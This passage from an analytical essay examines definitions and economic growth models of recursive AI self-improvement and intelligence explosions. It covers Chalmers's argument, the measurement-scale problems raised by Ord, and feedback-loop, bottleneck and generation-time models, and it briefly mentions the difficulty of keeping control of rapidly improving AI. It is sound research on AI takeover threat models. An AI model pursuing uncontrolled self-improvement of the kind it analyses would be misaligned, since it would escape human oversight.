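A scenario can also pass all the tests and be false. A famous model from 1960, which Thorstad mentions, was clear enough for everyone to see that it was wrong. It implied that world population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued in the same way.

### Competing definitions

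Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, chose not to rely on the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it inconsistently. Two of them give examples in a note for METR. All the definitions involve feedback in which models' capabilities affect how models improve. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to keep the percentage growth rate rising (super-exponential growth). Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

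People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started, depending on how they define it. If any feedback counts, it started long ago. But Yampolskiy distinguishes weak self-improvement, where a system gets better at its tasks, from strong self-improvement, where it gets better at improving itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses this distinction to put virtually all current language models in the weak class, and says that no system in use has convincingly reached the strong one.

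Cunningham and colleagues define two other terms. Self-sustaining acceleration happens when AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power. An intelligence explosion happens when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Thorstad's "singularity hypothesis" is that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that this growth will continue until there is a radical break in human history, with humanity's future in the hands of machines far more intelligent than people.

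Whether growth is "accelerating" depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. When a quantity goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4, the second gain is twice as large, but the relative growth is steady because the quantity doubles each time. Thorstad points out that most authors mean something faster than exponential growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

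Two imaginary futures show how much the definitions differ. In both, a company keeps its staff and its stock of chips the same size, and everyone agrees on a scale of general intelligence.

In the long climb, AI systems take over all of the company's AI research. Their intelligence keeps doubling every year for another ten years, then stops increasing. By then they are about a thousand times more intelligent than when they took over, and humanity's future depends on what they do.

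In the short spurt, AI systems do most of the research, but people still choose the projects. The systems' intelligence rises by 10% in the first month, 12% in the second and 14% in the third. Progress then stalls after a total gain of about 40%.

| Definition | What has to happen | Long climb | Short spurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | AI contributes to AI development | Yes | Yes |
| Full automation (Favaro and Clark) | AI does all the work of improving AI | Yes | No |
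| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs | No | Yes |
| Capability goes to infinity | Capability passes every finite level by some date | No | No |
| Singularity hypothesis | General intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until there is a radical break in history | Yes, in absolute terms | No |

The long climb would be one of the most important events in history, but it isn't a self-sustaining acceleration, because its growth rate never rises. The short spurt is a self-sustaining acceleration, even though it might be too minor to make the news. A law against self-sustaining acceleration would therefore forbid the spurt but not the climb.

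### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's few lines into an argument with explicit premises. He had presented the idea in a talk the year before, and a reviewer on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he refused to define his main terms. The paper does define them. "AI" is an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is a superintelligence. The argument is:

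1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers doesn't count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because then the conclusion would be almost trivial. But he admits that it isn't always clear what counts. If a shortage of chips stopped progress, for example, one could call the shortage a defeater or say that the systems never had the ability. This makes the argument harder to test.

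He gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to build a working copy of any machine. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers says they need an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain more and more accurately isn't extendible, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, because programmers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

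The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises by some percentage, skill at designing intelligent systems rises by at least the same percentage. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence, and the best machine they can design scores 110, or 10% more. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one that scores 10% more than the best machine people can design, which is 121. The next machine scores about 133, and the 49th scores more than 10,000, which is 100 times the human level.

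If the thesis is false, the gains may shrink from one machine to the next until the scores level off. Good's argument leaves the same possibility open.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing can't show that the thesis holds over many generations.

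None of the premises is that progress speeds up. Chalmers expects later steps to be quick because the machines will run on much faster hardware than brains, but that is a separate assumption. In a later reply to commentators, he defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. The long climb easily meets this definition if "rapid" can mean "within decades".

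### Doing without general intelligence

Chalmers's argument assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between systems. An older version of the idea has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues describe how the mathematician John von Neumann suggested in the late 1940s that machines below some critical size can only build machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, machines could build more complex ones, and the process could become "explosive". He called the relevant quantity "complication" but never defined it precisely.

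Chalmers tries to restate his argument using two narrower abilities in place of general intelligence. *G* is an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of that same ability. *H* is an ability that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning.

Let *G*′(*x*) be the highest level of *G* that system *x* could give to a system it creates. Chalmers calls *G* self-amplifying if people can create a system with more *G* than they have, and if any two systems *a* and *b* in the series that follows obey the rule

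$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)}\ge\frac{G(a)}{G(b)}\quad\text{whenever } G(a)>G(b)$$

This is the proportionality thesis again, with *G* in place of intelligence. Suppose people create a system with δ times their own *G*, where δ > 1. By the rule, that system can create one with at least δ times the *G* of the best system people could create. After *n* generations, *G* is at least δ<sup>*n*</sup> times the human level, which grows without bound as *n* increases.

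*H* then rises too, provided that a large enough increase in *G* always produces some increase in *H*, without limit. Chalmers says that this is a real question for each ability. It seems more plausible that better programmers would be better at science than that they would be happier. (But he adds that better designers might be better at creating happy systems.)

This version makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who rejects the conclusion can argue that *G* stops amplifying itself, that *H* doesn't increase along with *G*, or that something stops the systems from using their abilities. Chalmers thinks the last is the most serious obstacle, especially if people or machines don't want to create successors.

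But the new version still depends on the scale used to score the machines. In the earlier example, machines that score 100 and 110 can design machines that score 110 and 121. Both ratios are 1.1, so the rule holds. If each score is replaced by its base-10 logarithm, the three scores become 2, 2.0414 and 2.0828. The ratios are now 1.0207 and 1.0203, so the rule fails, even though the machines are the same.

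Chalmers acknowledges this problem, writing that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure. He proposes using only measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence well enough. That doesn't settle much, because few people have an intuition about whether one machine is 10% or 20% more intelligent than another.

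### Putting systems in order

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) separates two problems with measuring intelligence. People don't agree on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, and even if they did, they wouldn't know what number to give each system.

Researchers usually test AI systems on many benchmarks and combine the scores. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in law, while another scores 60 and 80. If both subjects count equally, the second system leads 70 to 65 on average. If mathematics counts twice as much, the first leads by about 73 to 67. Neither weighting is wrong, so there may be no fact about which system is more intelligent.

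People also disagree about what to measure. Ord mentions the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. On that view, a system that masters a game after ten examples may be more intelligent than one that plays slightly better after a million.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the usual assumption that one can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale. It suggests that AI may be a strange intelligence that is outstanding at some tasks and fails at others that seem obvious.

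On the other side, Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues that intelligence only has to exist in the fuzzy way that other concepts do. That is enough for some claims, such as "people are more intelligent than mice", which is clear and true although nobody has a precise definition of intelligence. But it isn't enough for claims about growth rates, which need numbers.

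### Giving them numbers

Suppose everyone agrees on the order, and that system A's score doubles every year while system B's grows even faster. The table also gives the base-2 logarithm of each score, which is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to that score.

| Year | A's score | Logarithm | B's score | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
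| 3 | 8 | 3 | 512 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 65,536 | 16 |

A's score grows exponentially, but its logarithm rises by only 1 each year. B's score multiplies by 2, then by 8, then by 32, so its growth is super-exponential. But the logarithm of B's score multiplies by 4, then by 2.25, then by about 1.8, so the logarithm's percentage growth is slowing. Whether B is accelerating in relative terms therefore depends on whether we measure its score or the logarithm of its score.

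This also applies to real scores. The Elo ratings that Engels and colleagues used for language models are logarithmic, because every 400 points of lead multiply a player's odds of winning by 10. If a chess program gains 400 points every few years against an unchanging opponent, then, ignoring draws, its odds of winning grow tenfold every few years.

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
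|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same chess program improves linearly when measured by its Elo rating and exponentially when measured by its odds of winning, while its probability of winning hardly rises after the first step. Ord says that people sometimes report linear progress in chess as if it were a fact about chess programs. Thorstad does something like this when he cites linear Elo gains as evidence that exponential growth in computing power produces only linear gains in intelligence.

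Ord's most surprising example is the average time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose a system does one task an hour and gets 90% right in its first year, 95% in its second and 100% in its third. On average, it fails once every 10 hours in the first year and once every 20 hours in the second. It never fails in the third, so the time between failures is infinite.

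By that measure, capability has gone to infinity in a finite time, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. But the system has only started getting the last 5% of its tasks right, and those tasks might be as narrow as reading postcodes.

Ord compares this to a problem in physics. When Karl Schwarzschild described black holes mathematically in 1916, one of his quantities became infinite at the edge of the black hole. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates and that nothing infinite happens there. Ord thinks some infinities in AI could be of this kind. His example is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. If it became infinite, the model would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or at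 anything else the test leaves out.

### What survives a change of scale

Some claims don't depend on the choice of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. A score and its logarithm are similar because the logarithm keeps growing without limit as the score does. So if the score passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too. A percentage isn't similar to either, because it can't go above 100.

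| Claim | Survives taking a logarithm? | Survives a switch to a scale with a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| One system is more capable than another | Yes | Yes |
| AI overtakes the best person in a certain year | Yes | Yes |
| Capability is growing exponentially | No | No |
| The percentage growth rate is rising | No | No |
| Capability passes every finite level before some date | Yes | No |

People argue most about whether AI progress is exponential and whether it is accelerating, but neither question has an answer until somebody says what they are measuring and why that scale is the right one.

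Some quantities avoid the problem because they have natural units. Everyone can agree on what it means for a computer to do twice as many calculations per second. Time also has natural units, and Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long each generation of AI takes.

### Chollet's objection

Seven years after Chalmers's paper, Chollet argued in an essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible and that general intelligence does not exist. He held that human intelligence is specialised in being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus. A human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to use its eight arms. Chollet concluded that improving only a system's brain cannot make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt cannot increase a factory's output without limit. The body, the surroundings and the culture would have to improve as well.

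He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that "all possible problems" includes worlds with no patterns, where a thousand heads in a row tell you nothing about the next coin toss. But our world has patterns, and some methods are better than others at finding them.

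He gives the example of predicting a coin that may be biased. One method always says that the chance of heads is 73%. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Another method, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 50% and learns. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the chance of heads as

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 151/227, or about 67%. Once it has seen a couple of hundred tosses, the rule does almost as well as the fixed method on the 73% coin, and much better on other coins. But if the coin keeps alternating between heads and tails, the rule's estimate stays at about 50%, while a person soon spots the pattern. In this sense, a person is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed method. People are similarly more general than octopuses, since they can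 walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although neither evolved to do so.

Yudkowsky grants that any system needs some experience of its surroundings but denies that it must have a lot. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed human knowledge of the game in three days.

I think Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, but his examples show less than he needs. They work because one method does at least about as well as another on every task and much better on some. We can then rank the two methods without weighing different skills against each other, but we can't rank two systems that are each better at different things. The examples also don't provide a numerical measure. Go, unlike many kinds of research, has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and determine who won each one.

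Chollet himself also seems to have moved some way towards measuring intelligence. If intelligence is how efficiently a system learns, people can compare systems by it. Thorstad suggests Chollet's approach as one way to make the explosion hypothesis more precise.

Another part of their disagreement looks like a dispute about scales. Chollet says that self-improving systems are everywhere, such as armies that use what they conquer to conquer more, and that civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving, but only at a linear pace. Yudkowsky replies that the exponential growth of world economic output refutes this. But the logarithm of output has grown roughly linearly, so both could be describing the same history. Neither explains why his scale is the right one for intelligence.

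Yudkowsky has a better answer to the claim that self-improvement is nothing new. He says that if "self-improvement" covers every process whose growth produces more growth, it covers both savings accounts and nuclear bombs, and we still have to ask how fast a given process grows.

### Which versions pass

The broadest definitions do well on two of the three tests. People could probably agree on whether AI contributes to AI research, or does all of it, without a scale of intelligence. But these definitions fail the outcome test because they don't imply anything about the speed of progress. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good. Even if AI did all the research, there might be no explosion if new ideas became harder to find or some other input ran short.

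Thorstad's singularity hypothesis fails the stability test because whether general intelligence is growing at an accelerating rate depends on the scale used to measure it. He formulated the hypothesis to argue against it, but critics face the same problem, since the claim that intelligence grows too slowly for an explosion also depends on the scale.

Chalmers's argument is stronger. If the proportionality thesis holds on some scale and there are no defeaters, the machines keep getting better, and changing the scale afterwards doesn't alter that. His definition of AI++ is weaker because it relies on a comparison with the gap between a person and a mouse, and ranking things doesn't establish how far apart they are. A clearer definition would be a machine that beats the best human experts 99 times out of 100 in nearly every field.

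Self-sustaining acceleration passes the tests best, as long as it means acceleration in efficiency rather than intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the amount needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The figure would differ for another level of ability, but its units aren't arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues can also derive how strong the feedback must be for efficiency growth to keep accelerating on its own.

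Even this version is unstable near the threshold. Suppose the first generation of AI brings a gain of 1 unit, and each later gain is either 99% or 101% as large as the one before. After ten generations, the total gain is 9.6 units in the first case and 10.5 in the second, a difference nobody could detect with current measurements. After a thousand, it is 100 units in the first case and about 2.1 million in the second. Ord warns that feedback loops are "exquisitely sensitive to fine differences" near such borderlines. Forecasts for the next few generations can therefore be fairly reliable even when nobody can say whether growth will eventually level off.

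Using efficiency also has a drawback, because models could become enormously cheaper to train while their capabilities reach a limit. Ord calls an explosion measured this way an "efficiency explosion", and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence.

People who have to supervise AI may find it more useful to leave out growth rates and ask how many months AI will take to get from matching the best human AI researchers to beating the best experts in nearly every field. People would still have to agree on which contests to use for the comparison, and the answer would depend somewhat on how high they set the standard. But a month is the same length whatever scale is used to measure intelligence, and 3 months would mean something very different from 120 months.

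## Under what conditions would self-improvement accelerate?

Better AI can speed up AI research, but each new discovery may be harder than the last. Progress accelerates on its own only if the first effect outweighs the second. Researchers have built several models to work out exactly when that happens, most of which track efficiency instead of intelligence.

### The basic equation

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model to a given level of ability takes half as much computing power. Ord starts from the simplest model of self-improvement:

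$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^r$$

The left-hand side is how fast *A* is rising, and *k* is a positive constant that sets the pace. The exponent *r* determines how much current efficiency affects further progress.

| *r* | Speed of progress after *A* doubles | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | Linear |
| 1/2 | 1.4 times as fast | Faster than linear, but the percentage growth rate falls |
| 1 | Twice as fast | Exponential, with a constant percentage growth rate |
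| 2 | Four times as fast | The percentage growth rate rises, and *A* passes every finite level before some date |

Ord calls the last type singular growth. In this equation, any *r* above 1 leads to it, even 1.01.

He isn't sure that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. Something would stop the process first, such as a limit on how efficient software can be. But the equation could still describe a long stretch of progress before that, just as exponential growth describes bacteria well until they run out of food.

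### When ideas get harder to find

The basic equation doesn't explain what determines *r*. Many recent models take their explanation from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed this equation for technological progress in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. They duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

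Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. If the number stays the same while *A* doubles, the percentage growth rate falls by about 24%.

With a fixed number of researchers, *r* is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Jones suggested that technology has nevertheless grown exponentially because it also allowed the population to grow exponentially.

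AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. If AI systems can do research as well as people, the amount of research labour is

$$L=CA$$

where *C* is the computing power available for research. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

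So *r* is now 1 + λ − β. If the stock of chips stays fixed, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

In the example, *r* is 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, with β at 0.8, *r* is 0.8. The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
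|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 13% shorter | 15% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 15 weeks | 3.5 years |
| Total time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Time for *A* to become infinite | 7.7 years | Never |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define *r* differently, as the ratio λ/β, in a report for the research group Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). This ratio would be 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. It is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so both versions of *r* have the same threshold.

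In these equations, AI supplies more researchers but not more intelligent ones. A thousand average mathematicians may never prove a theorem that one brilliant mathematician could. Ord thinks the model gives something like a lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more than adding researchers.

### A jump in speed without acceleration

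Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would then speed up immediately, whether or not it kept accelerating.

If automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 and λ is 0.6, progress becomes 1,000<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 63, times as fast. If *r* is 0.8, progress then slows, but the percentage growth rate of efficiency doesn't return to its old level until efficiency has risen a billionfold. If efficiency used to double every year, that rise would take about 7 years instead of 30.

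Software would probably reach some limit long before a billionfold improvement. But a process that "fizzles out" in the mathematical sense could still change the world first. Ord similarly argues that making research ten times faster would fit a decade of human progress into each year, even with no further acceleration.

### Following the feedback loops

Jones's equation assumes that λ and β are constant. Cunningham and colleagues use a more flexible method based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. They draw a diagram of AI development in which each arrow has an elasticity, then trace the paths by which greater efficiency leads to further improvements.

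Their basic model has two loops. In the self-feedback loop, existing efficiency makes new improvements easier or harder to find. In Jones's equation, this elasticity is 1 − β. In the core loop, greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. To get the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. They then add the loops together, and growth in efficiency accelerates on its own if

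$$\varepsilon_{\text{self}}+\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2>1$$

where ε<sub>1</sub> is the elasticity of capabilities with respect to efficiency and ε<sub>2</sub> is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to capabilities.

Suppose 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and making AI 1% more capable speeds up the discovery of improvements by 1.2%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If the self-feedback loop also has a strength of 0.6, the total is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If its strength is 0.2, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. These totals match the two values of *r* in the earlier example, because *r* is the total elasticity when the elasticities are constant.

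The condition doesn't depend on the exact scale used to measure capabilities. If a new scale made one of the core loop's elasticities twice as large, it would make the other half as large. Researchers can also use the condition without knowing the full equation behind AI progress, as long as they can measure the elasticities. But the condition applies only to the present, because the elasticities can change. Passing the threshold today doesn't mean that growth will accelerate next year.

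Cunningham and colleagues also consider a loop in which AI finds ways to run models with less compute, so the same chips can do more research, including research on training. Since the loops add up, this one could push the total over the threshold even if the core loop were too weak to reach it alone.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck weakens a loop when one input becomes plentiful and another stays scarce. How much it weakens the loop depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. Gas and electric heating are substitutes, because a household with enough of one can do without the other. Cars and drivers are complements, because a taxi firm with ten drivers gains almost nothing from its hundredth car.

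Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu apply this distinction to AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Research needs both thinking and computing power for experiments. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week and its AI researchers propose 1,000. If thinking is a good substitute for experiments, the researchers can choose the most informative 100 and learn much more than before. If the two are strong complements, the researchers soon learn nearly all they can from 100 experiments, and more thinking adds little.

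Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of chips would slow progress, but argue that it might not prevent an explosion. Forethought notes in its summary of their report that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continues, the company's chips could soon run 200 experiments a week, and then 400. This argument is good if small experiments are enough, but much weaker if researchers have to test ideas on models about as large as the ones they plan to release. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments need more computing power as the final training run gets larger.

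Other inputs could run short too:

- **Human labour.** AI might write and test code well but have poor judgement about which projects are worthwhile. People would still have to choose the projects, and research could go no faster than they did.
- **Computing power to run AI researchers.** A more capable model contributes less if the company can't afford to run many copies of it.
- **Data.** An efficient training method doesn't help much with a skill for which there are few good examples.
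- **Computing power for training.** Some algorithms are better only in very large training runs.

To illustrate the last problem, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model's capability is

$$\min(A,T)\times T$$

where *T* is the computing power used to train it. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it any further does nothing until the company gets more chips. They add that developers may have found so many algorithms of this kind because they expected to keep getting more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that made better use of what they had.

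Progress can also speed up briefly and then slow down if AI is good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that cost £50 million each, and AI can improve only one. Making that procedure ten times cheaper reduces the total cost from £100 million to £55 million. Making it ten times cheaper again saves only another £4.5 million. However good AI gets at this work, the total never falls below £50 million, so overall efficiency can't more than double. A similar problem arises when a procedure is already close to its limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

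Acceleration could also be limited to a few fields, because only the skills that AI uses to improve algorithms have to feed back into research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could rapidly get better at writing software and solving mathematical problems, where answers are easy to check, while progress elsewhere remained slow. Such a system might improve itself for a long time and still excel in too few fields to count as a superintelligence.

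### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation allows for crowding but puts no limit on how fast research can go. If λ is 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so they do a year's work in about two hours. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot-making factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

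AI research has similar limits. Parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts to finish, and faster chips shorten that wait, but more chips don't. AIs doing research also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. This might be easier for them than for people, since a new copy of a model can start with everything the others know. But copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

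He calls whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time "parallelization technology". It includes software for coordinating teams of AI agents and simulators that let engineers test several ideas at once. In his model, either this technology or the amount of research labour limits progress, whichever is scarcer. There are three possibilities once AI has taken over the research:

- If the technology improves at least as quickly as research labour grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
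- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the efficiency of AI itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

So λ > β is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model. It is necessary because limits on parallel work can't strengthen a loop that is too weak without them. Nobody seems to know how fast parallelization technology can improve, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied it.

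### Paying for more chips

Companies can respond to some bottlenecks by buying more of whatever is scarce. If better AI earns them more money, they can spend it on chips and data, which makes the next AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback loop could cause acceleration even without better algorithms, if each improvement brought in enough income and the extra chips improved AI enough. They expect it to be slower than the loop through algorithms.

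Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine both kinds of loop and find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research, along with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to singular growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. This condition matters because the tasks that resist automation longest are the most likely to become bottlenecks.

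In a review of the economics of AI, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up the economy's transformation but might not cause it alone. Fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth even without automated research. An economy could therefore grow explosively by making more machines, with little improvement in their intelligence.

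### How long each generation takes

In the growth equations, progress is continuous, as if each tiny improvement immediately helped with the next. In practice, a new model can't help build its successor until someone has trained it. Ord calls the time for one pass around the loop the generation time, and shows that it greatly affects what is possible.

Take the basic equation with *k* = 1 and *r* = 2:

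$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^2$$

If *A* starts at 1, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If improvements instead arrive at fixed intervals, and each adds *A*<sup>2</sup> to *A*, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, and the next number is more than three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite after every step. The same is true of any other rule for how much each step adds, because only a finite number of steps fit into a given period and each adds a finite amount.

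Growth can become singular only if the steps keep getting shorter. Let *T<sub>n</sub>* be the length of the *n*-th step and Δ*A<sub>n</sub>* be the amount it adds to *A*. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n<\infty\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\Delta A_n=\infty$$

Infinitely many steps must fit into a finite time, and together they must raise *A* without limit. If the steps shorten too slowly, even very large gains per step aren't enough.

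The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. If AI systems did the research needed to make computers faster, each doubling would also make those systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years.

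The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if speeds don't double with each generation. He assumed that the length of a generation is inversely proportional to its computers' speed. If the *n*-th generation is *n*<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first, the total time is about 1.64 times the length of the first generation. If it is only *n* times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

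But nobody can design, make and install new chips in an arbitrarily short time. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years, and each later one takes three months. At four years, when speed would have become infinite without this limit, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed grows exponentially, at 16-fold a year.

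Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly start at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI took over and shortened the self-improvement loop. Growth would settle at a faster exponential rate once the loop couldn't get any shorter, then level off as AI approached some limit. He notes that an AI system can already take just seconds to rewrite the software that controls how it uses its tools, but this is such a small part of AI development that the gains probably run out quickly. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades.

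The theorem determines whether growth is singular, not whether it is dangerously fast. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th step takes time proportional to 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. If the first step takes a day, *A* becomes infinite after about 101 days, but after 100 days it has risen by only about 516. If every step takes a day, a sequence that starts 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806 passes three million on the fifth day but never becomes infinite. The second process would be much more worrying for someone trying to keep control of an AI system. Amodei's proposed wait between generations would rule out singular growth, but not rapid growth like that of the second process.

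### Acceleration that runs out

Acceleration may also stop because progress gets harder, even if generations remain short. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease, which is how many people each patient infects on average. An epidemic grows if that number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For AI, Burtsev asks whether a small improvement leads to a larger or smaller improvement in the next round. His reproduction number is

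$$R=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the share of that gain that gets through testing, training and deployment into the next system. Their product is the transmitted gain. The denominator, σ, is how much harder the improvement makes further progress.

Jones's model is a special case of Burtsev's. If capability is the logarithm of efficiency, the transmitted gain is λ and the growing difficulty is β, so *R* is λ/β, the ratio that Eth and Davidson use. Jones keeps β constant, while Burtsev lets progress become harder at an increasing rate.

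Suppose capability, *x*, is 0 today and can't go above 1 with current methods. The transmitted gain is always 3, so raising *x* by 0.01 makes research about 3% more productive. The growing difficulty is 2/(1 − *x*).

| *x* | Transmitted gain | Growing difficulty | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

Improvements amplify one another until *x* reaches 1/3. After that, AI keeps improving with its own help, but each gain leads to a smaller one. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

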